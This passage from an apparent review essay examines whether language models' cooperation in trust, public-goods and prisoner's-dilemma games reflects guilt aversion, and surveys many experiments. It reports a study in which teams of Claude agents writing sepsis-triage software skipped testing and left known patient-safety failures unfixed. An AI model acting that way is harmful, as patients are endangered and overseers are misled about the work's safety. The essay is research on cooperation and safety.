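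Bin Tareaf tested more directly whether models follow payoffs. He changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer got 40 points instead of nothing, then offered the models between 10 and 50 points. A self-interested responder should now reject anything below 40. Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill did so reliably, and it was the only one trained in step-by-step reasoning. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, so it used roughly the same cutoff as people do in the ordinary game and ignored the new rule.

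Some reasoning models follow payoffs, but others may still follow habits they picked up in training. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, follows payoffs while GPT-4o over-cooperates. But in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, offered people far more than it offered an AI.

Some of the models' responses depended on how the options were presented, not on payoffs or people. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A researcher who used only one order could easily have mistaken the effect of the order for a social preference.

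### Newer models and trust

Trustors' choices are harder to interpret than trustees' because sending money can be a gift or a selfish bet on getting more back. People send about half of what they have. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly sent nothing, everything or a simple fraction of their money.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest test of newer models that make their own choices. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, most of them over several rounds, and scored trust from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. The average was 0.57 for Anthropic's six models, 0.44 for Google's and 0.40 for OpenAI's. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the total, close to what people offer.

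Models that showed trust didn't always cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B had a trust score of 0.59 but cooperated only 20 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

The last round of these games is the most informative because cooperation can no longer bring future benefits. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation looks like a way to build its reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 percent of the time in the ninth round and 57 percent in the tenth. Guilt could explain this, but so could a norm of returning cooperation, since Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after the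 other player had cooperated and only 5 percent of the time after a defection.

Affonso's figures for the strongest models are rough, because each model played every game only once against each opponent. The opponents were simple programs with fixed rules, such as copying the model's last move. These programs have no expectations that a model could disappoint, although the model may not have known what it was playing against.

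### Did anyone measure what the partner expected?

These experiments provide little direct evidence about guilt aversion. Ou, Yan, Affonso, and Araujo and Uhlig, with their coauthors, neither told the model what its partner expected nor asked it to guess. Ma varied personas, stakes and the relationship between the players, Zhang and colleagues varied the persona, and Bin Tareaf varied the payoffs and the prompt's wording and layout, but none of them varied the partner's expectations. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) comes somewhat closer by comparing models' beliefs with their behavior, but its models play the trustor rather than the trustee, who is the player able to let the other down.

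Several of the experiments may have changed expectations by accident. A human partner might expect more than an AI, a friend more than a stranger, and a trustor who sends 12 points more than one who sends 4. But each of these differences also gives the model another reason to be generous, and nobody recorded whether beta changed.

The usual test on people would be hard to run on these models because it depends on differences between individuals. Charness and Dufwenberg compared trustees who had a high beta with trustees who had a low one, but a single model given the same prompt 50 times often makes nearly the same choice every time. Even when the task is to imitate a human population, models produce too little variety. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, among them recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks that included predicting how people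 play economic games. The general-purpose models predicted the average human response better than models specially trained on behavioral data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

This uniformity would make a disclosed-belief design easier to run on models than on people. An experimenter could change only the partner's stated expectation in the prompt and see whether the model gives more when the partner expects more.

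## How do language models behave in public-goods games and other group dilemmas?

Guilt aversion predicts that a group member will contribute more when she thinks the other members expect more from her. The main experiments on language models in group dilemmas did not tell the models what the other players expected or ask them to guess. They varied how much the models reasoned, how much the group could lose and whether the players had signed a contract. Guilt aversion also makes predictions about some of these factors.

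### Does reasoning make models contribute less?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public-goods game with groups of four. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a pot. The experimenters double the pot and split it equally, so a player who contributes loses 50 points and gives each of the other three 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when the researchers made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first.

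They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, and had all of them play a dictator game.

| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Contributed to the pot | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 50% and 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% and 2% | 47% and 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23% and 0% | 49% and 28% |
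| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% and 93% | 41% and 32% |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but for Claude the difference was small. The models in some pairs probably also differ in other training, so the test on GPT-4o better isolates the effect of reasoning. But the extra steps in that test may have introduced new considerations as well as more reasoning. In one trial, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to ensure its self-interest, which the prompt did not mention.

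Guilt aversion could explain the drop if reasoning changes what a model thinks the other players expect. A guilt-averse player who works through the game and concludes that nobody expects her to contribute can keep her points without guilt.

DeepSeek-R1's choices fit this account well. It never contributed to the pot but gave away 28 percent as a dictator, so it wasn't purely selfish. Simple altruism doesn't explain its choices either, because each point a player loses by contributing to the public-goods game brings the others three in total, while each point a dictator gives away brings the recipient only one. A guilt-averse model would behave this way if it thought that recipients expect something and group members expect nothing. But so would an inequality-averse model that expected the others to keep their points, since contributing all its points alone would leave it with 50 and everyone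 else with 150. R1 might also have learned different textbook answers for the two games. We can't choose between these explanations without measuring R1's beliefs.

Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version. In groups with two copies each of GPT-4o and o1, GPT-4o first contributed 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's average contribution rate settled below 50 percent. A guilt-averse player might respond like this, because players who contribute little probably expect little from others. But a player who simply matches the others' contributions would do the same.

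Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6. Before contributing, players choose between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. In the human experiment that the game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B), and the reasoning models between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting).

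These results support the paper's title less clearly than they seem to. o3-mini contributed more tokens at higher reasoning settings (9.3 at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high), though the researchers ran the high setting only once. Sanctions also make the game a poor test of guilt, since a selfish player may contribute to earn rewards or avoid punishment.

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the others had been contributing around 10 tokens, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing. Players who contribute 10 tokens each presumably expect something in return, so a guilt-averse player should have been more reluctant to contribute nothing. The explanation gives no sign that disappointing the others mattered, though models' stated reasons aren't always what produced their choices.

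### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Newer models don't consistently contribute less when they reason. Affonso tested models on ten cooperation games, three of them public-goods games, and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Two models played both with and without a thinking mode, which comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39 and 40 percent of the time in both modes. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. These rates combine all ten games, so they could hide an effect specific to public-goods games.

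Reasoning may instead make models more responsive to payoffs and partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating gives the highest payoff whatever the other player does, while non-reasoning models sometimes failed to. A model that follows payoffs closely will free-ride in a one-shot public-goods game and cooperate in a harmony game, which could explain why reasoning looked so harmful in the 2025 experiments.

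### Do models cooperate more when others have more to lose?

Guilt aversion also predicts that players who expect cooperation will cooperate less when a lone cooperator gets more. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lone cooperator gets 2 points, and a theta of 0.25 is enough to sustain cooperation between players who expect it. If the lone cooperator got 8 points instead, defecting would still gain 2 points but would disappoint the other player by only 2, so the theta needed would rise to 1.

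Cera Palatsi and colleagues varied this payoff. Llama, the model whose choices came closest to people's (a correlation of 0.89), cooperated more when the lone cooperator got more, the opposite of what guilt aversion predicts. This suggests that Llama responded to the risk of cooperating alone, which shrinks as that payoff rises. Guilt might still have had some effect, but if so, it was weaker than the effect of this risk.

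In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a **collective-risk dilemma**, in which a group must reach a target to avoid a loss. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the group falls short, everyone loses all their remaining units with a probability given in the prompt.

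Guilt aversion predicts that contributions will depend on this probability. Suppose everyone expects the group to reach the target through equal contributions, leaving each player with 20 units. At a 10 percent risk, a player who contributes nothing finishes with 36 units on average, a gain of 16. The other five each face a 10 percent chance of losing their 20 units, an average loss of 10 units in total. A player therefore needs a theta of at least 1.6 to contribute, about five times the average that Attanasi and his coauthors estimated for people. At a 30 percent risk, a theta of about 0.27 is enough, and from 50 percent even a selfish player would contribute if the others did their share. With no risk, contributing helps nobody, so even an extremely guilt-averse player should keep everything.

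Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk.

| Average units contributed per player | No risk | 10% or 90% risk | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
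| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

("Selfish goal" means that the prompt told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered to it.)

Neither simple guilt nor altruism can explain the contributions in the first column, since nobody gains from them, but a broader kind of guilt might. Attanasi and his coauthors found that some people live up to a bystander's expectations even when the bystander has no money at stake, and a model could likewise contribute because the others expect it to. But the models may just have treated reaching the target as their task, since they read in the standard prompt that the group "must" reach it. More neutral wording changed little, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated contributions at zero risk for two of the four models and greatly reduced them for a third.

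Only GPT-5.6 Luna's choices fit simple guilt. It contributed nothing when there was no risk and an equal share otherwise. A strong dislike of risk would produce the same pattern, but under the selfish goal the model contributed much less at a 10 percent risk and as much as before at 90 percent. This suggests that at low risk it had been contributing partly for the group's sake. Its motive could be altruism as easily as guilt, since nobody varied what the group expected.

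Qwen3-235B failed in a way that fits neither guilt nor selfishness. It usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target only 2 percent of the time. Skipping the last contribution saves a player 2 units, but if the group needs that contribution to reach the target, skipping it also risks the roughly 22 units the player has left. When the chance of losing them is above about 9 percent, skipping lowers even a selfish player's expected payoff. Qwen skipped the last contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't. It seems to have followed a rule about last rounds, perhaps one learned from texts on other games.

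The partners' behavior affected the models' contributions more than the size of the risk did. In some games, Huynh and colleagues paired a model with five simple programs that always contributed nothing or always contributed 4 units. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing once the target was out of reach or already met. Qwen and Grok kept contributing even though it could no longer help anyone. They may have miscounted, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

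Group size also affects which behavior spreads. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for public-goods and similar games, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded. They then simulated users who copy whichever combination of model and instruction earns more. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everyone earned less. In guilt-aversion theory, guilt needn't weaken as a group grows, but that won't keep guilt-averse agents in use if users switch to whichever agents earn the most.

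### Do contracts make models cooperate?

Guilt aversion predicts more cooperation after players sign a contract, because the contract should raise what each expects of the other. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play prisoner's dilemmas and two-player public-goods games, with and without a moral context. In one context, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the other two, competing companies decide whether to protect users' privacy and whether to avoid polluting, respectively.

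Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral context. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 percent, while Qwen3-235B's rose only from 0 to 8 percent. Most models cooperated at their highest rate in the contract version. Rewording some of the prompts without changing their meaning moved GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's cooperation rates by only about 2 percentage points on average, so the exact phrasing probably doesn't explain these differences.

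The contract results fit guilt aversion, but they fit a dislike of breaking one's word just as well. Experiments on people's promises have the same problem. The contract version also differs from the others because the players are partners rather than competitors. In the public-goods version of the privacy context, the rules specified how much each company should contribute, which made the expectation explicit. Yet models cooperated least in the privacy context. That is mild evidence against the idea that models simply do what others expect, though the privacy figure also includes prisoner's dilemmas, which had no such rule.

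A better test would keep the contract and change only what the partner expects. One prompt could state that the partner is counting on an honest report, and another that the partner has heard the contract is widely ignored. Guilt aversion predicts more honesty in the first case. If the model is honest only because it agreed to the contract, it should be equally honest in both.

### Do agents in a team leave problems to each other?

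*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams doing realistic work. In the main task, a single agent or a team writes software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents are told that the software should catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but doing both is impossible. Each team has a manager and eight coders, all copies of the same Claude model, and each coder writes one part of the software.

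Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so capability doesn't predict the size of the gap.

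The researchers attribute much of the gap to **diffusion of responsibility**, in which people or agents who would prevent a harm when acting alone fail to do so in a group. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, the average gap in the sepsis task was 24 points. It fell to 17 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software and noticed the harm, and to 4 after they accounted for whether any had tried to fix it. This analysis is only suggestive, because the model that labeled the agents' behavior knew how each run had turned out. In the news task, the same behaviors explained much less of the gap.

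The theory of guilt from blame predicts something similar. In the example of the two possible thieves, blame deters theft less because the victim's suspicion is split between them. By the same logic, one of eight coders has less blame to fear than a coder working alone, though this is an inference that Srinivasan and colleagues don't make. In their experiment, naming one coder as safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, which is consistent with putting the blame back on a single agent. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, reach a related conclusion in a formal model, where a group avoids diffusion only if one member makes the decision alone. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that Naumov and Tao use a different notion of diffusion, which concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented.

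The comparison with the thieves is loose, however. The victim of the theft doesn't know who took the money, but when a team delivers unsafe software, clearly none of the coders fixed it, so each could bear the full blame. If so, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety should have worked about as well as naming a lead, but it didn't reliably help. Simple guilt could also produce diffusion of responsibility, since a coder who assumes that a colleague will fix the problem doesn't expect to let anyone down.

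A simpler explanation is that the coders followed instructions. Their developers train them to stay within their assigned task, and making the whole system safe was the safety lead's task. Srinivasan and colleagues also had some managers write down the safety requirements for everyone, which made the coders' goals explicit. This raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points, but the coders didn't test the software or notice problems more often. They seem to have made more cautious choices within their own parts but still left the safety of the whole system to someone else.

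## Can language models work out what others expect of them?

A guilt-averse trustee estimates what the trustor expects and then lets that estimate affect his choice. A language model could fail at either step. It might correctly estimate that the trustor expects 8 dollars and keep the money anyway, or it might act to avoid disappointing her but wrongly estimate that she expects nothing.

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. Researchers often test it with questions about characters in short stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that language models often do well on these tests but can fail when the story changes slightly. They instead used games in which a player who misjudges the opponent earns less.

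### Inferring beliefs from play

The experiment had 251 human players and 2,099 model agents, which were separate runs of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the opponents were computer programs, although the human players thought they were playing against another person.

In the **inspection game**, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. A person or language model plays the employee and earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise. A program plays the employer and learns from the employee's choices over 150 rounds, so it can exploit an employee who always does the same thing. An employee who flipped a coin every round would earn 25 points per round on average.

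The researchers compared several rules for predicting the employee's choices. The simplest ignores the employer and repeats whatever has paid well. A second rule tracks how often the employer inspects, which gives the employee a first-order belief. A third adds a second-order belief:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (employer's move − old estimate) + κ × (employee's move − beta)

The estimate is the probability that the employer won't inspect. The employer's move is 1 if he didn't inspect, and the employee's is 1 if he worked. Beta is the probability of working that the employee thinks the employer assigned to him. If the employee works when he thinks the employer expected him to shirk, the last term is positive, because he expects the employer to trust him more and inspect less. The weights η and κ set how much the employee learns from each kind of surprise.

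| Player | Average points per round | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Second-order beliefs |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Second-order beliefs |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Repeats what paid well |
| GPT-4.1, asked to predict | 27.8 | Second-order beliefs |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Repeats what paid well |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | 25.1 | First-order beliefs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Works at a fixed rate |
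| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to predict | 22.4 | Second-order beliefs |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in 99 percent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95 percent. Asking the models to predict the employer's next move before choosing raised their earnings considerably, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, and neither earned noticeably more than it would have by flipping a coin. The prompt may have helped these two mainly by making them less predictable.

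The last column of the table is therefore weak evidence of how well a model anticipates its opponent. Second-order beliefs fit Gemini's choices best, yet Gemini earned less than it would have by flipping a coin. The fit for GPT-5 was also imperfect. Simulated players using the second-order rule worked about as often as GPT-5 and earned about as much, but they changed their move in 43 percent of rounds, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.

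The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each kind of opponent. A level-0 player follows her own habits, such as playing mostly rock. A level-1 player expects this and plays paper. A level-2 player who has mostly played rock expects the other player to respond with paper, so she plays scissors. A player does best by reasoning exactly one level deeper than the opponent. Even beating a level-1 opponent requires a second-order belief, because that opponent acts on what it expects the player to do.

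GPT-5 scored higher than people against opponents at all three levels, and its score rose as its opponents became more sophisticated. People's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell a lot. For each round, Sohail and colleagues also estimated what level each player thought the opponent was using. By this measure, GPT-5 reasoned one level deeper than every opponent, while people and DeepSeek clearly did so only against level 0.

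The comparison with people wasn't entirely fair, because GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds per choice and no record of earlier rounds. The estimates of reasoning depth are also uncertain, because they exclude the 45 percent of rounds in which no single level was more than 50 percent likely, and because players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. GPT-5's high scores, which don't depend on these estimates, still show that it can outplay programs that react to its behavior, whether or not it does so by thinking about what they expect.

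### Asking a model what its opponent expects

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, directly asked a model for its second-order beliefs. They used a game of hide-and-seek in which both players choose between two options, and the seeker wins if the choices match. The opponents were programs that calculate how likely the model is to choose each option, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent expected.

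GPT-5.4 was bad at estimating its opponents' expectations. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering "50 percent" would have been off by about 11. That baseline is hard to beat because the opponents' expectations were usually close to 50 percent. But a small model trained on this game made better predictions from the same information, so the earlier rounds contained useful clues.

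When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what its opponent actually expected, it chose the best option in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it relied on its own estimate. It also could calculate the probability of the opponent's next move when given the opponent's exact rules, and did so almost perfectly in 96 percent of cases.

GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors doesn't contradict this, because a player can win such games with rough estimates. In hide-and-seek, for example, a player only needs to know which option the opponent is more likely to choose. Guilt aversion can require more precision. In the trust game without the die, a trustee with a theta of 0.6 shares if his beta is at least 0.67. If the trustor thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he will share, and he underestimates her estimate by 16 points, he keeps the money and lets her down.

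In a one-shot trust game, the trustee has no earlier rounds to learn from, so he has to estimate what the trustor expects from what he knows about people in general. Language models may be better at this kind of estimate, since their training text contains many descriptions of what people expect from each other. A researcher could test this by asking a model what the trustors in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment expected and comparing its answers with the guesses those trustors made.

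### Reading an opponent and caring about a partner

A hider in hide-and-seek and a guilt-averse trustee both need to work out what the other player expects them to do. The hider uses this belief to hide where the seeker doesn't expect him to be, while the trustee uses it to give the trustor at least what she expects.

A selfish trustee keeps the 14 dollars no matter how well he understands the trustor. Understanding her could even make him more dangerous, because he could work out which promise would persuade her to go in, make it, and then break it. High scores in competitive games are therefore evidence that a model can estimate beta, but they don't measure its theta.

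### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what that person will do. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on stories about what characters know and do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the resulting behavior only 28.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised this to 63.2 percent. A possible explanation, from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that models use information about mental states only when a question looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

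Larger models have the problem too. *DialToM* (2026) tested 14 models on inferring people's mental states and on using those states to forecast a conversation. All of them did worse at forecasting, but the gap was much smaller for Gemini 3 Pro than for DeepSeek V3.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* compared models' predictions about other people with the choices the models made when playing those people in a trust game. Gemma 2 27B and two versions of Llama 3.1 each played 50 invented people, who could send a trustee up to 10 dollars. The researchers also asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness would affect people's trust or the amount they sent. For each trait, they ranked groups of people by the model's prediction and by the amount it sent when playing them. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

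| What the researchers asked (median correlation across nine traits) | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are more trusting? (game not mentioned) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Which groups are more trusting? (game explained) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How much will each group send? | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The results varied greatly between traits. For openness, the rankings matched perfectly for every model and question, but for education, the correlation was always negative. These correlations are rough because each trait had only a few groups. With two groups, as for citizenship, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The models also exaggerated how much some traits mattered. When they predicted amounts in dollars, they overestimated the share of the variation that openness explained by about 55 percentage points.

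The researchers then added each model's own stated beliefs to the prompt. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers slightly altered the beliefs first, the models' choices mostly failed to follow them, with a correlation of 0.30 at most.

In a longer version of the game, the models forecast how much their own characters would send in each of six rounds. Their forecasts were generally worse for rounds further ahead.

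This is only indirect evidence about guilt aversion, because the models stated beliefs about the people they were playing, not about what a partner expected. The models are also old, and the researchers suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent. Still, the results suggest that a model may not act on a belief it has just stated.

### Is the stated belief the one behind the choice?

Suppose a model says that the trustor expects 8 dollars, and then shares. Its belief about what she expects may have led it to share. But it may instead have shared because it tends to split money equally, and estimated 8 dollars only because someone asked.

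In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs in the internal activity of three open models. They trained simple programs called probes to infer facts from this activity, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, so asking a model what it believes can miss information it has.

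The models didn't use this information well, however. In repeated two-player games, the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to shift its belief about its opponent, its choices moved in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the beliefs influenced the choices only weakly. These were first-order beliefs, and the models had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason.

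A different test needs no access to a model's internal activity. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models in one conversation how likely a patient was to have a disease, and in another whether they would diagnose it. Suppose a model gives several patients the same 30 percent chance but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model must have used information that its stated belief left out.

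By this standard, the stated beliefs were incomplete for every model on every task, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Adding the model's choice to its stated belief improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

The same method could work for beta. A researcher could show a model messages from real trustors whose expectations were recorded, then ask it in separate conversations what each trustor expects and whether it would share. If the model shares more often with trustors who expected more, even when it reports the same beta for them, its reported beta misses some information related to their expectations that affects its choices.

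Separate conversations matter because asking the question can change the choice, as it did in the inspection game. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found a similar effect in auctions and in a procedure for assigning students to schools. Honesty is the best strategy in both, whatever anyone else does, yet prompting four older models to think about the other players' actions or beliefs made them play worse overall. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a poker agent's written beliefs about its opponents changed its decisions.

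## Does guilt aversion explain why language models cooperate?

Guilt aversion can explain a model's cooperation only if the model cooperates more when its partner expects more, while the payoffs and messages stay the same. Experimenters have tested this on people by showing them what their partner expects. A brief search in late 2026 found no published study that does the same with a language model, so there is no direct evidence either way.

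The closest existing experiment is in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They used similarity scores from 0 to 100 percent and kept the payoffs fixed. Replacing the similarity score with the other player's expectation would make this a test of guilt aversion. Until someone runs that test, guilt aversion is one possible explanation among others for results from experiments that weren't designed to test it.

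### Similarity to the partner

Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. Self-interest could produce this pattern if a model treats the score as the chance that both players make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating would then earn more on average at any score above 67 percent. This reasoning is controversial because neither player's choice causes the other's. However, the models' written reasoning suggests they used it, since they often mentioned their own payoff and rarely the group's welfare.

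When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. These models cooperate so rarely in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that there is little cooperation for guilt to explain. They could still be guilt-averse, because even very guilt-averse players defect if they think nobody expects them to cooperate.

Similarity should matter less in a trust game, where the trustee faces a different choice from the trustor and already knows that the trustor chose to trust.

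### Fairness and helpfulness

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play a dictator game. Most offered close to half, while Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick offered little. The researchers explained the offers with inequality aversion, estimating that for eight of the models, each dollar of advantage over the recipient reduced the model's utility as much as losing $1.50 to $3.70, compared with less than 50 cents for people. The size of these estimates deserves little weight. Any aversion above 50 cents makes a dictator give exactly half, so offers near half can't easily distinguish an aversion of 60 cents from one of $3.

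*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "guilt parameter" of about 0.54 for a Gemma model, but the parameter measures this same dislike of being ahead, not guilt aversion.

A fixed dislike of unequal payoffs also can't explain why the description of the game mattered. Cook and colleagues found that models made more self-interested choices when the prompt presented the same division of money as a currency exchange. Guilt aversion could explain this, since people don't expect generosity at a currency exchange. But the researchers didn't measure what the models predicted the recipient would expect, and a model might have learned that people share gifts but don't share in trades.

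Trained helpfulness may also explain the cooperation. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and an equal split looks considerate. The offers depended heavily on the model's role, which partly supports this explanation. Llama 4 Scout suggested an offer of about 1 percent when it advised the dictator but offered about 45 percent when it played the dictator. The low figure makes sense because a helpful adviser looks after its client. The results for Mistral Small 3.1 are harder to explain this way. It offered about 16 percent in a first-person version, where the recipient was apparently the user, and about 44 percent when the prompt described the recipient as "Player B". A model trained mainly to please its user should have offered more when the user was the recipient.

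Inequality aversion measured in a dictator game may not predict behavior elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared three language models' answers on 15 preference tests, five of them newly designed, with their play in three group dilemmas. They estimated how much weight each language model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, allowing for errors such as short-sightedness and a tendency to repeat the last move. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict play in the dilemmas, although a model of play in one dilemma had some success predicting play in the others.

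None of the four motives depends on beliefs, so this method would misclassify a guilt-averse model. If such a model contributed in order to avoid disappointing its partner, the estimates would probably show concern for the partner's payoff instead. The partner was also a simple program whose rule the prompt disclosed, so the model had little reason to think it could disappoint anyone.

### Reciprocity in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

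Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to identify models' motives in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*. They ran a prisoner's dilemma 200 times each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In this version, one player moves first and the other sees the move before choosing. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5.

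| How often the second player cooperated | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% |

Guilt aversion makes the unusual prediction that second players will cooperate at least as often after a defection as after cooperation, unless they think that defectors expect far less cooperation. If the first player cooperated, the second player gives up 20 points by cooperating and gives the first player 25 more. If the first player defected, she gives up only 5 points by cooperating and gives the first player 40 more. Beta is her estimate of the probability that the first player assigned to her cooperating. She cooperates if theta times beta is at least 0.8 in the first case and at least 0.125 in the second.

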